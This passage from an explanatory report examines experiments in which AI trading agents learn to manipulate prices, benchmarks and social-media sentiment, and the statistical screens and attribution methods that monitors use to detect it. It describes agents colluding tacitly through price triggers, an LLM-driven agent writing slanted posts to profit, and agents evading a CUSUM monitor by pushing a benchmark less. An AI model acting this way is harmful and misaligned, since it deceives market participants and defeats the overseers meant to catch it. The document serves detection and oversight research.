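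It is also unclear what the agent learned. Its reward at each step adds the price times the quantity for a purchase, although a purchase costs money. The researchers acknowledge that this formula explains why the agent learned to buy first. When they reversed the sign, it learned to sell first. The profits in the table are real within the simulation, because the tests counted actual cash. But the agent may have bought steadily because buying scored well, and the compulsory sale at the last step may then have completed a profitable pattern. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the agent discovered the plan than it would be if the reward had been the cash itself.

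### Speculators that plan ahead together

Several AI agents can also learn to push a price together. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Both used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of its estimated payoff for each action in each situation, tries actions, and updates the table after each result.

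In the first set, AI speculators received information about an asset's value and decided how heavily to trade on it. Speculators who all trade heavily reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would trade less heavily and earn more. The agents earned more than competing traders would when market noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate.

The agents made high profits both with little noise and with a lot, but for different reasons. With little noise, they learned a price trigger. They all traded gently while the price stayed within a certain range, and if it left that range, they all traded aggressively for a while. An agent that traded aggressively on its own would move the price and set off this punishment, so it had a reason to hold back. With a lot of noise, there was no such threat. Agents had bad luck with aggressive trades early on and stopped trying them, which happened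 to leave them all better off. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". A monitor that saw only the high profits could not tell which mechanism had produced them.

In the second set of experiments, the agents could plan ahead by anticipating how their trades would affect later conditions. The market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) contains a few informed speculators, feedback investors who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited means to do so. When the asset's value rises, the AI speculators buy more than the news justifies. The feedback investors follow, the price overshoots, and the speculators sell to them as it comes back down. The same scheme works in reverse when the asset's value falls.

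Dou explains that this is harder than ordinary collusion. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator would like to sell before the others, so the plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. And if a speculator fails to do its share of the buying and no bubble appears, the others can do little to punish it, because there are no large profits to take away. The agents overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. They settled on the destabilising strategy when feedback trading was strong.

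These AI speculators profit from the asset whose price they move, so they have no hidden exposure elsewhere. They coordinate without messages because each agent can tell from the price whether the others are keeping to the plan. If agents with hidden outside contracts learned to coordinate this way, a monitor that read all their communications would find no sign of it.

Goldstein argues that such results carry over to real markets better than laboratory studies of people do, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, while an AI agent cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is fair for a simple Q-learning agent, which acts only on the values in its table. But the real market can still differ from the simulated one. Real feedback investors may stop following after losing money a few times, and Tsaknaki and colleagues show that a realistic level of noise can make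 a profitable plan very hard to recognise.

### An agent that trades and writes posts

The shared signal can also be text. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built an AI agent that trades shares and controls a language model that writes posts for a simulated social media feed. Like the benchmark manipulator, the agent influences one system, the feed, and gains in another, the stock market, but its exposure consists of shares that it trades itself.

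The market replays the complete historical order flow of the Nasdaq exchange for selected shares and days, and the agent's own orders go into the same order book. About every 30 seconds, the agent chooses two numbers. The first is how many shares to buy or sell, subject to a limit of 1,000 shares held in either direction. The second, between −1 and 1, sets the mood of its next post. The program turns this second number into words such as "extremely negative" and gives them to a small Llama model from Meta, together with a list of recent orders. The agent's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, with no term for the posts.

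Byrd also included a second software trader that reads a random sample of posts about once a minute. A separate language model labels each post positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence score. The trader adds up the scores for each label and trades in the direction of the largest total. For example, one positive post with a score of 0.9 outweighs two negative ones at 0.5 and 0.3, so the trader buys. Most of the posts in the feed come from simulated analysts and day traders who comment on the real order flow.

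Byrd found that the agent learned to raise its reward and profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. It only had to find that certain combinations of mood and position tended to be followed by a more valuable portfolio, without being told that praise for a share it owned might raise the price.

Earning the same money by honest prediction would have been difficult, so an agent in this position has a lot to gain from a reader it can influence. Byrd first tested the trading agent alone on eight companies' shares and one fund. It made a profit on average in all nine during the periods it had trained on, but in only four during later periods of the same days.

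The reader was easy to influence, though, because it always traded on what it read and did not learn from its losses or check who had written a post. The experiment shows that an AI agent can find and use a way to influence a reader that reliably responds, but not how large the effect would be on a feed with thousands of readers, many of whom ignore or distrust what they see.

### What the outputs gave away

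Someone reading the posts would have had little chance of seeing the motive. The language model that wrote them was given recent orders and a mood, but not the agent's shares or reward. The trading network, which does not use language, set the enthusiastic mood. Questioning the language model, or reading any reasoning it wrote down, would at most have revealed an instruction to feel positive.

Tone did not help distinguish the agent's posts from ordinary ones either. One of the agent's posts predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple, but a simulated analyst with nothing to gain began a post in the same feed with "APPLE INVESTORS REJOICE!" and went on to describe a buying frenzy. The agent's post also oddly interpreted a series of sell orders as a sign of investors' confidence. But a small language model can misread a list of orders without any motive, and a monitor that treated bad analysis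 as evidence of manipulation would flag many social media posts that aren't manipulative.

The monitor would have learned more from the agent's trades. Someone who believes their own post will probably keep their shares, whereas a manipulator has a reason to sell to the people the post persuaded. Honest investors also take profits, so one sale after a positive post proves little. The monitor would need to see the pattern repeatedly and know that the same agent controls the posting and trading accounts.

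In the benchmark simulation, the agents' only outputs were their orders. A single order from the manipulator did not stand out, because its offset of 2,500 was close to the standard deviation of the background traders' private values, about 2,240. A monitor that saw a high bid could reasonably conclude that the bidder wanted the security more than most. The manipulator's orders over fifty arrivals revealed more, because a background trader bids below its valuation and asks above it, while a manipulator pushing upwards raises both its bids and its asking prices. But a monitor cannot observe valuations, and a trader with a strong honest wish to own the security would also bid high and be reluctant to sell.

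The experiments can be compared by what a monitor with the records of only one system would find.

| Experiment | Where the agent acts | Where it gains | What the records of the first system contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shearer and colleagues | Order book | Outside holding | High or low orders and a trading loss |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Market for one asset | Same market | Steady buying, one sale and a small profit |
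| Dou | Market for one asset | Same market | Several traders who buy and sell in step and profit |
| Byrd | Social media feed | Stock market | Enthusiastic posts among many others |

When the gain arises in the same market, the monitor's records include both the trades that moved the price and the accounts that profited, though the monitor still has to rule out lucky trading. In the other two cases, the records show a loss or no money at all, and the agent has no reason to mention its stake. The most informative outputs are therefore likely to be actions that cost the agent money, such as paying above its valuation, because an agent gives up almost nothing by writing a message and can learn to write whatever sways the reader.

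This conclusion applies to agents like those in these experiments, whose motive lies in a trained network that does not produce language. A language model that itself decides what to buy might write its motive down, particularly if it reasons in text before it acts and has no reason to hide it. A monitor should read such text when it is available. A mention of the outside contracts is strong evidence of the motive, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it, because the motive may come from a part of the system that never writes.

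### Whether deployed agents do this

All of these experiments took place in simulated markets, although Byrd's replayed real orders. They show that AI agents can learn to move a signal for gain under the right conditions. There is very little evidence on how often agents in use meet those conditions.

Researchers cannot tell which trades come from learning agents. Goldstein writes that no data is available on which market participants rely on which algorithms, and gives this as a reason for using simulations. Michael Wellman, one of the researchers behind the benchmark simulation, said in an undated Future of Life Institute article that financial firms use machine learning to a significant extent, but that nobody outside them knows how much manipulation is automated.

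Regulators have mostly described what could happen rather than actual cases. For example, according to Gizmodo, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that autonomous trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to swing the market.

A lack of documented cases is informative only if a case would probably have become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that deployed agents are manipulating benchmarks, and a 10 per cent chance that a case would be public by now if they were. Having heard of none, that person should lower the first estimate from 50 per cent to about 47. If the chance of a public case were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 9. The lower chance of discovery seems closer to the truth, because there is no data on who uses which algorithms and the trading losses involved look like ordinary mistakes.

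Even if a regulator caught such an agent by examining its trades, the regulator might record an ordinary trading offence by the firm without establishing whether a person or a learning agent had chosen the strategy.

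## Watching the signal for signs of distortion

Aggregate monitoring looks for distortion in the shared signal before trying to identify who caused it. The monitor needs only the signal's history and, ideally, other numbers that should move with it, so it can work without knowing which agents are active or what contracts their principals hold. It uses this data to estimate the value the signal would have had without interference, and the main screens differ in how they make that estimate.

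### Comparing the signal with a reference

The simplest screen averages the signal's deviation from its expected value over many days. Ordinary noise mostly cancels out, while a constant push does not. In the worked example, the daily noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an average over *n* days has a standard error, or typical random error, of 2/√*n*. The agent's push of 0.4 points stands three standard errors from zero when

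*n* = (3 × 2 / 0.4)² = 225 days

That is nearly eleven months of trading, during which the firm nets 45 million dollars.

The monitor can shorten the wait by using a reference, a number that responds to the same news as the benchmark but that the agent cannot move, such as the price of the same good in a distant market. The monitor predicts the benchmark from the reference and studies only the prediction error. If the reference explains 90 per cent of the variance, the remaining variance is 0.4 instead of 4, and the wait falls to 9 × 0.4 / 0.4² = 22.5, or about 23 days.

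Both figures apply when the agent pushes by the same amount in the same direction every day, the noise on one day is independent of the noise on the next, and the monitor knows the benchmark's normal average. Even then, the monitor has only an even chance of detecting the push within the stated time, because noise is as likely to leave the average below three standard errors as above. The table shows how the wait changes under other conditions.

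| Situation | Days without a reference | Days with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.4 points, even chance of detection | 225 | 23 |
| Same push, 90 per cent chance of detection | 458 | 46 |
| Constant push of 0.2 points, even chance | 900 | 90 |
| Push of 0.4 points, up or down at random, even chance | 11,250 | 113 |

The last row applies to a firm whose contracts sometimes gain from a rise and sometimes from a fall. Its pushes average zero, so the monitor has to look for extra variance instead. Without a reference, the variance rises only from 4 to 4.16.

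Noise that persists from day to day also lengthens the wait. A correlation of 0.3 between one day's noise and the next raises it from 225 days to about 418. If the agent pushes on only 10 days in 1,000, the average distortion is 0.004 points, and the same test would need more than 2 million days. If the settlement dates are known, a monitor can test only those days and needs just 23 observations, but collecting them takes almost two years when contracts settle monthly.

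The agent's push must also not affect the reference. If half of the push spreads to it, only 0.2 points remain in the difference, and the wait grows from 23 days to 90. The references that track a benchmark most closely are often the easiest to contaminate. Traders who buy in the cheaper of two markets and sell in the more expensive one keep the prices close together, which also spreads the push from one market to the other.

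### Reversals and bunching

A price that rises because an agent is buying often falls back when the agent stops, so the monitor can compare the price during the measurement window with the price shortly afterwards. Little news arrives in that time, so this comparison has less noise than one across a whole day. If the 2 points of daily noise build up evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, the noise over half an hour is about 0.55 points. If a push of 0.4 points disappeared within that half hour each day, the average price change would be three standard errors from zero after about 17 days, even without a reference.

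Honest trading also produces reversals. For example, the price can fall back as sellers arrive after an index fund buys at the close. Some manipulation causes no reversal. In the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated, each trade had a permanent effect on the price, so a monitor looking for reversals could miss the manipulation.

When a signal combines separate submissions, bunching among them can be a sign of distortion. LIBOR's calculation dropped the four lowest quotes, so a bank that wanted a lower rate gained nothing by lowering its quote further once it was among those four. Several banks with the same aim would have had reason to quote near the cut-off, and their quotes would bunch there. *LIBOR troubles*, by Fernández Bariviera and colleagues, summarises work by Snider and Youle, who found a compact cluster of this kind and attributed it to banks' trading positions. But banks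 that face the same market and hear the same news will also submit similar quotes, so the monitor needs to know how much bunching is normal.

### Keeping a running sum

A monitor that waits 225 days before looking will be late if the push began on the first day. A cumulative sum detector, or CUSUM, updates its evidence daily. Let *x* be the day's deviation from the expected value. The running sum *S* is

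*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − *k*)

and the detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the distortion that the monitor wants to catch, here 0.2 points. On innocent days *x* averages zero, so the sum tends to drift down, and the formula stops it from going below zero. When the agent adds 0.4 points, the sum rises by 0.2 a day on average.

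To catch upward pushes, the monitor keeps a running sum that starts at zero. Each day it adds that day's deviation minus 0.2, and it resets the sum to zero if the result is negative. If the deviations on four days are 0.9, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.5, the sum goes to 0.7, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.4. A deviation of −1.8 on the fifth day would reset it to zero. The monitor keeps a second sum, with the signs of the deviations reversed, to catch downward pushes.

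The threshold *h* sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. With the clean reference, a threshold of about 4.6 points gives one false alarm per 1,000 days without a push, according to a standard approximation. The detector then catches the 0.4-point push after about 22 days on average. Without the reference, the same false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 29.5 points, and detection takes about 111 days. That is shorter than 225 days because this threshold requires less evidence.

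An agent can adapt to the detector by pushing the signal less. At 0.2 points a day, the firm nets 150,000 dollars a day, three-quarters of the maximum, but the average time to an alarm rises from 22 days to about 71. The firm would make more than 10 million dollars before the alarm, compared with about 4.4 million at the push that maximizes daily profit. An agent trained on total profit, with a penalty for being caught, could learn to push less without knowing the formula.

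### What the LIBOR screens found

LIBOR is an unusually good test case for these screens because regulators later confirmed that human bankers had distorted it. The first public warning came in May 2008, when the *Wall Street Journal* compared the published rates with a reference, the cost of insuring against the banks' default, and reported that the rates were lower than that cost implied.

*Libor at crossroads* (Fernández Bariviera, Guercio and colleagues, 2018) reviews several similar comparisons by academic researchers. Taylor and Williams documented that LIBOR had detached from other short-term rates. Monticini and Thornton looked for sudden breaks in the gap between LIBOR and the rate on certificates of deposit, and found evidence that banks had under-reported their rates. Such a gap can also open because lenders have become more worried about banks failing, which Taylor and Williams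 gave as part of their explanation. The comparison rates were largely free of manipulation, but the financial crisis had changed their normal relationship with LIBOR.

Abrantes-Metz and others tried a test that needed no reference. They examined the second digits of daily LIBOR rates from 1987 to 2008 and compared their frequencies with a uniform pattern, in which all ten digits are equally common, and with Benford's law, under which 0 is the most common second digit, at about 12 per cent, and 9 the least common, at about 8.5. The digits fitted both patterns over the whole period but neither after the subprime crisis began. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because interest rates move slowly. A rate that stays between 5.30 and 5.39 for six months has a second digit of 3 every day, even if nobody manipulates it.

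*Libor at crossroads* measures how random the sequence of Libor rates was. It covers 28 series, with seven loan lengths in each of four currencies, from 2001 to 2015. For every four consecutive days, the researchers recorded only the order of the rates from lowest to highest, which has 24 possibilities. They then calculated the permutation entropy, which is 1 when all 24 orders are equally common and falls towards 0 as a few come to dominate. A second measure, statistical complexity, captures structure in the pattern and is near 0 for a fully random series. The researchers calculated both measures over 300-day windows, each starting 20 days after the previous one.

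In sterling, euros and Swiss francs, entropy was above 0.8 and complexity below 0.2 from 2001 to 2005. The series then became less random, most of all between 2007 and 2012, and later recovered. Rates for loans of one to three months changed the most, while overnight and twelve-month rates changed the least. Fernández Bariviera and colleagues suggest that loan lengths may have differed because contracts used some rates more widely than others. They note that the recovery began when regulators fined the banks, but acknowledge that the crisis itself may have caused the loss of randomness.

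That alternative is hard to dismiss. When central banks cut rates repeatedly, LIBOR falls for many days in a row and a few orders dominate. The method also treats ties as a fixed order, so a rate that stays unchanged for several days looks less random. A more basic problem is that the method cannot detect a steady push, because adding the same amount to every day's rate leaves the order of the days, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. In the worked example, this screen would have no power against an agent that added 0.4 points every day.

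*LIBOR troubles* uses predictability in a different way. The researchers fitted a formula to the first 700 daily sterling rates in a series from January 1999 to October 2008. The formula has 15 coefficients and predicts a rate from four earlier rates, their squares and their products. Its forecasts were poor from 2002 to 2006, as economists would expect for a competitive price, but very good in 2007 and 2008, at each of four horizons from 7 to 16 days. Fernández Bariviera and colleagues call this "an indirect proof of LIBOR manipulation", reasoning that manipulation adds a predictable component.

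The result doesn't fully support the inference. Sterling rates in 2007 and much of 2008 were close to those of 1999 and 2000, the years the researchers used to fit the formula, so the formula may have worked better simply because rates had returned to that range. Testing it on a comparable rate that nobody manipulated would help show which explanation is right. The researchers accept that a court is unlikely to treat a statistical procedure as proof, but argue that manipulation would still be harder to sustain if regulators used one.

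*The Fellowship of LIBOR* (Lerner, 2016) examines the individual quotes of 18 banks over 313 business days in 2011 and 2012. Lerner reasoned that if the banks were answering honestly and separately, their deviations from the published rate should be unrelated. He removed the part of each quote that LIBOR explained, adjusted six banks' quotes for credit quality, and compared how the remaining deviations moved together over time and at different frequencies. The correlation between Citibank and JPMorgan was 0.98, compared with up to about 0.2 for random series.

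Lerner regards the match as a possible sign of manipulation but says he has no statistical test for what counts as a high correlation. His credit adjustment is also a weak control for these two banks, because he estimated both banks' default risk from the US Treasury bill rate. The two estimates therefore move together and contain no information specific to either bank. Anything else that affected large American banks in common could still produce the correlation. Studies that also use the banks' own exposures can go further, because those exposures help predict which way each bank would want to push.

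### The dispute over the VIX

For the VIX, there was no agreed answer to check the screens against. VIX futures and options pay according to a settlement value. Cboe, the exchange that runs the index, calculates this value from an opening auction of options on the S&P 500 share index. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, called the strike. The VIX calculation uses out-of-the-money options, which would pay nothing if the S&P 500 stayed where it was.

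The formula weights each option's price by the gap between neighbouring strikes, divided by the square of the strike. If the gaps are equal, a dollar of price counts four times as much at a strike of 1,500 as at 3,000. The weight jumps where the gap between strikes widens. A manipulator trying to move the index cheaply would trade more in the options with higher weights and avoid options outside the calculation.

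Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading volume jumped at settlement in the out-of-the-money options that the VIX uses and not in others. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the index, and volume also changed sharply where the option weights did. This pattern is much more specific than heavy trading alone, because traders with an ordinary interest in S&P 500 options would have no obvious reason to follow the VIX formula so closely.

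Hedgers, however, do have a reason. A fund that holds VIX futures as protection against market turmoil, and wants to keep that protection after they expire, can buy the same options in the same proportions at the auction. Griffin and Shams tested this explanation and the possibility that traders gather at the auction because they expect to find others there. They compared put options (rights to sell) with call options (rights to buy), checked the number of outstanding contracts around settlement, and looked at a similar European volatility contract that settles in a different way. They concluded that the results fitted manipulation and not the innocent explanations.

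If hedging alone produced the surge, one might expect a similar one in Europe, so a missing surge there is some evidence of another motive. The evidence is not decisive, because Europe's different settlement procedure also changes when and how an honest hedger needs to trade.

BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that Cboe rejected the accusation and said the patterns have innocent explanations. In April 2018, the exchange's chairman and president published an open letter calling the trading "normal and legitimate" and saying that Griffin and Shams had misunderstood how traders use and settle VIX contracts. According to *The CBOE and VIX* (2018), an article from CAIA, an association of investment professionals, the letter was partly a response to the auction on 18 April, when a single trader submitted orders that made up about 90 per cent of the buying interest. In the letter,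 Cboe acknowledged that the settlement value was higher than people might have expected but said that the process had worked as intended.

Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, replied that this was exactly how such a manipulation would work. He argued that honest traders try to limit their effect on prices, whereas this trader had not. His argument is strong for an ordinary buyer but weaker for a hedger. If a fund's futures settle at a value calculated from the same auction where it buys its replacement options, it pays more for the options when the price rises but also receives more on the futures. The two roughly cancel when the positions match, so the fund has little reason to limit its effect on the price. Distinguishing this fund from a manipulator would require comparing the size of its futures position with the size of its options purchase.

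Leininger's *Essays on Derivatives Markets* (2024) came closer to making that comparison, using Cboe data that separates investors by class. Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024) summarises the study, which covers January 2011 to August 2018. Customers, a class that includes hedge funds and money managers, moved prices in their favour during the auction and spread their trades across options in proportion to each one's influence on the VIX. Changes in their exposure the day before also predicted which way the settlement would move. Leininger estimates that settlement deviations distorted payments by $4.7 billion and earned customers $91 million.

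These findings make a purely accidental pattern less likely. But they describe a whole class of investors, so the customers who moved the price may not have been the ones who profited. Some who profited may have guessed which way other people's hedging would push the auction and taken positions in advance. Neither side says how much of the trading came from algorithms, and none of this evidence shows an AI agent was involved.

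Both sides seemed to agree that a thin auction was a problem. Cboe said it was moving the VIX options to a trading system that let more participants quote prices at the opening. This should make the settlement value more expensive to move, and an exchange can do it without deciding who is guilty.

### Detectors trained on market data

The screens described so far test for a pattern the monitor specified in advance. An anomaly detector instead learns from past data what ordinary trading looks like and gives a high score to anything that differs. Its inputs may include prices, volumes and the speed at which they change. One common type, an autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original from them. It reconstructs familiar observations well, so a large error indicates something unusual.

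Unusual trading is often innocent, and researchers have few confirmed cases of manipulation to compare it with. Regulators rarely publish the exact dates and times of manipulation, so many studies insert artificial manipulation into real data or use simulated trading. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses the Indian regulator's interim order against Jane Street, which lists 18 days in 2023 and 2024 on which the firm allegedly traded bank shares and related contracts to move an index in favour of its options. The firm allegedly pushed the index sharply one way and then let it reverse on 15 of those days, and pushed it throughout the last hour of trading on the other three.

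Their detector uses three inputs for each minute: the option's price, its implied volatility (the future volatility that the price implies), and the speed at which its delta changes. Delta measures how much an option's price moves when the index moves by one point. A rapid push and reversal makes delta rise and fall quickly, even if neither the index nor the option reaches an unusual level. To calculate the speed, the researchers average the last 15 observations of delta and divide the change in that average by the minutes elapsed. Hourly data would smooth away much of a ten-minute push.

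The detector was trained on data from 2022, which contains none of the listed days. Its thresholds were set on 2023 data, and it was tested on 2024. The autoencoder flagged all 10 of the listed days in 2024, but it also flagged 31 of the other 199 days, so about 24 per cent of its 41 alerts were listed days. An alternative that compared each minute against similar market conditions reduced the alerts to 26 but missed three listed days.

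A detector that flagged 41 of the 209 days at random would catch about two of the ten, so this one clearly did better than chance. But the listed days were fairly common, at nearly 5 per cent of the year. At the earlier rate of 10 manipulated days in 1,000, a detector with the same error rates would produce about 164 alerts, and only about 6 per cent of them would be correct.

The true performance could be better, because some of the other 199 days may also have involved manipulation. The regulator first picked the 30 most profitable days for close review, so it could have missed similar trading that earned less. The 10 listed days are uncertain too, since Jane Street disputes the regulator's order.

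Chen and Hybinette looked for signs that the unlisted alerts were also manipulation. For each alert, they calculated how much each of the three inputs had contributed to the score. The mix on unlisted days was almost identical to the mix on listed days, with an average similarity of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. But high similarity is easy to reach with only three inputs. A day on which all three contributed equally would have a similarity of about 0.96 to the average alert. The researchers say that the shared mix could just be typical of extreme days, and the two highest-scoring unlisted alerts fell on 4 and 5 June 2024, around the time India's general election results came out.

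They also compared the listed days with ten others of similar volatility and found that delta still changed differently. But they chose those ten from days the detector had not flagged, and delta is one of the detector's inputs, so this choice made a difference in delta more likely.

The method worked only partly in a US case against a human trader, Harsh Patel, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of pumping up the price of thinly traded shares and selling within minutes. The speed of price changes was almost useless as a signal, because extreme one-minute changes are common in such shares. A score for the shape of the move, a ten-minute rise followed by a fall within five, worked better. It ranked a randomly chosen day of alleged manipulation above a randomly chosen other day 91 per cent of the time for one share and 81 per cent for another. A separate detector, tested on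 a wider set of shares, caught 30 of 31 days of alleged manipulation but also flagged more than half of the comparison days.

These cases involve fast, forceful trading, so the results provide little evidence about an AI agent that adds a fifth of a standard deviation at each close. The three Indian days with pressure in the last hour are a closer match, and two of them had the weakest speed signals of all 18 listed days. On one, 10 July 2024, the index was nearly flat in the final hour, possibly because the selling had prevented a rise. Three of the seven detectors in the study's main comparison missed that day, but the autoencoder flagged it. The regulator could see the alleged pressure only in records that identified the traders. In those records, the trading in question made up more than 35 per cent of that hour's market-wide volume in futures on the index's constituent shares.

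## Tracing a distortion to one agent

A screen on the signal can show that a benchmark closed too high without showing who pushed it. To find out, a monitor has to estimate each agent's influence:

influence = signal with the agent's actions − signal without them

*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) defines a trader's market impact in the same way, as the difference between the price with the trader's orders and what the price would have been without them under the same market conditions. Exchange records contain only the price with the orders, so the monitor has to estimate the price without them.

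Suppose an agent's ordinary purchases for clients raise the benchmark by 0.1 points and its extra purchases raise it by another 0.4. Its influence is then 0.5 points, but its distortion is only 0.4. The example below assumes that the agent had no client orders to fill near the close, so its influence and distortion are both 0.4 points.

### Why deleting the agent's trades misleads

Suppose 100 units change hands in the closing window. The agent buys 20 of them at an average price of 101, and other traders exchange the remaining 80 at an average of 100.5. The benchmark is the average over all 100 units, 100.6. If the monitor deletes the agent's trades and averages the rest, it gets 100.5 and estimates the agent's influence at 0.1 points. This estimate is too low because the agent's buying also raised the prices at which the others traded. Without it, they would have traded at an average of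 100.2.

A more careful monitor might replay the window under the exchange's matching rules, using every recorded order except the agent's. Suppose the average is then 99.9, which implies an influence of 0.7 points. This estimate is too high, since some of the recorded sellers came only because the price was rising. They would have stayed away without the agent, but the replay still includes their orders, which push the price down.

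| Method | Estimated benchmark without the agent | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's trades and average the rest | 100.5 | 0.1 |
| Rerun all other orders as recorded | 99.9 | 0.7 |
| Rerun with traders who respond to the price | 100.2 | 0.4 |

The rerun can also understate the agent's influence. If other traders had copied the agent's buying, their purchases would stay in the record and hold the price up.

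Agents' later reactions to an action can account for much of its effect. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. In one run where the treatment failed, they estimated an 82 per cent chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI system at the tenth step. They attributed 45.6 per cent of this effect to what the clinician and the AI system would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition.

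*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) isolates the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen other agents. It first works out how the other agents would have behaved after the changed action, then reruns history with the original action but makes the chosen agents behave in that new way. Triantafyllou and colleagues show by counterexample that this part and the effect of the changed action with everyone's later behaviour held fixed need not add up to the total effect. This is because the agents' reactions can matter more or less depending on what else has changed.

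Deletion also fails when several agents move a signal together. Suppose two agents each cast enough votes to lift a product from third place in a ranking to first. Deleting either agent's votes leaves the product in first place, so each agent seems to have no influence, even though deleting both would return it to third. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide an effect among agents with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. Here the agent that joins first adds two places and the other adds none, so on average each gets credit for one place. The rule gives an honest voter the same credit as a dishonest one who cast the same votes.

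### Impact models, random changes and replay

A price-impact model uses past trading to estimate how far an order of a given size moves the price. If each unit bought near the close has typically raised the average by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.005, the agent's 20 units raised it by about 0.4 points, give or take 0.1. The estimate includes other traders' usual reactions, because those reactions also affected past prices.

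It describes an average day, though, and the same 20 units might move the price by 0.8 points on a day with few sellers. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* therefore conditions on what happened in the market that day. It runs a model of the order book twice, with and without the trader's orders, and uses the same random shocks both times so that any difference between the runs comes from the orders.

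Confounding is harder to fix. Traders often buy because good news has arrived, and the news would have raised the price anyway. A model fitted to such trades will overstate the buyers' influence because its estimate includes the effect of the news.

Randomly changing the agent's access removes this problem. Suppose an exchange tosses a coin each day and bars the agent from the closing window on tails. News is equally likely on both kinds of day, so any lasting difference in the average benchmark comes from the agent's presence. With daily noise of 2 points, the difference between the two averages after *n* days has a standard error of 4/√*n*. The agent's effect of 0.4 points reaches three standard errors after 900 days, or after 90 days with the clean reference described earlier. The test takes four times as long as it would if the monitor already knew the benchmark's normal average, because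 the monitor must estimate two averages, each from half of the days.

An exchange may reasonably hesitate to bar a customer at random for 90 days. The agent might also learn to buy just before the window on days when it cannot trade during the window. An experiment that starts today cannot show how the agent affected last month's benchmark.

Investigators can use replay to examine past days. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) replayed a recorded market with and without an extra agent and compared the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer in the two runs every millisecond. The agent's orders ranged from half to ten times the quantity available at the best price. On average, the two midpoints converged again more than a minute after the orders. The method itself causes some of this convergence, because the recorded traders keep posting the prices they posted on the original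 day, so this kind of replay is a poor way to find out whether an agent's effect lasts.

*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) compared replay with a neural network that generates new orders in response to the market. An agent's temporary effect on the price was larger in the replay, where recorded traders were less likely than the network to refill the price levels that the agent had used up. How much this matters depends on the agent's size. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), which tested a trading algorithm on recorded futures data, describes the assumption that nobody reacts to the algorithm as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5 per cent of trading and strained at 6.9 per cent. The agent in the example bought 20 per cent of the units in the window, so a plain replay would be unreliable.

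A simulator with responsive traders is only as accurate as its model of how they respond. When a trader is an AI agent, a monitor with the agent's logged inputs and access to its model can partly avoid this problem by rerunning the agent with one thing changed, which is impossible with a human trader.

### Who trades with whom

A monitor that has no suspect can compare the agents with one another. Researchers have done this mostly with human traders' accounts, by drawing a network in which each account is a point and each sale is an arrow from seller to buyer.

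In *Distinguishing manipulated stocks via trading network analysis*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2011) built trading networks from 44 million transactions in 108 Chinese stocks in 2004. China's securities regulator had found manipulation in eight of the stocks, and the researchers compared each of these with stocks of the same size and industry. Accounts in the manipulated stocks had traded with more partners on average, which the researchers attributed to groups of manipulators trading among themselves to make the stock look active.

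They also compared price changes with the ratio of sellers to buyers. In most ordinary stocks, this ratio tended to rise with the price, because a large buyer pushes the price up by buying from many small holders. The link was weaker in the manipulated stocks. These measures identify suspicious stocks but don't show which accounts are suspicious. Eight cases are also too few to estimate how often the method would be wrong elsewhere.

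Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2013), in *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation*, looked for suspicious accounts in 43 stocks traded in Shenzhen in 2003. They searched for three patterns:

- An account sells shares to itself. This creates the appearance of trading without any change of owner, although a firm that runs two programs through one account could do it by accident.
- Two accounts sell the same stock back and forth. Ten of the 43 stocks had no such pairs.
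- One account sells to the same buyer repeatedly. Every stock had examples, some with more than 100 trades, and Jiang and colleagues accept that two traders can meet repeatedly by coincidence.

Volatility and trading volume peaked around these trades, which the researchers took as support for manipulation. But two accounts are also more likely to trade with each other by chance when the market is busy, so the peak could have an innocent cause. The researchers describe the traders only as potential manipulators.

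Other methods search for larger groups. Palshikar and Apte, whose work Jiang and colleagues review, used clustering to find sets of accounts in which each account both buys from and sells to every other. Islam and colleagues looked for shares that pass from account to account and return to the first seller.

All of these methods depend on manipulators trading with one another. The benchmark agent buys from traders outside the scheme, so it leaves no loops even if it divides its orders among twenty accounts. A method by Wang and others suits this case better. It adds up each account's orders over short intervals and groups the accounts whose totals rise and fall together, whether or not they trade with each other.

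### Two coins that always match

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin every morning and buy late if it comes up heads, and their coins always match. Each agent's record, taken alone, still looks exactly like a series of fair tosses, so a test that examines one agent at a time will flag these two as often as it flags innocent agents. The test's power equals its false-positive rate, however many days of data it uses.

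The two agents' records are very suspicious when compared, because they match on all 20 days. Two separate coins would match on any given day with probability one half, and on all 20 days with probability 1 in 1,048,576. The matching also means that both agents buy late on half of the days instead of a quarter, so they push the benchmark together twice as often.

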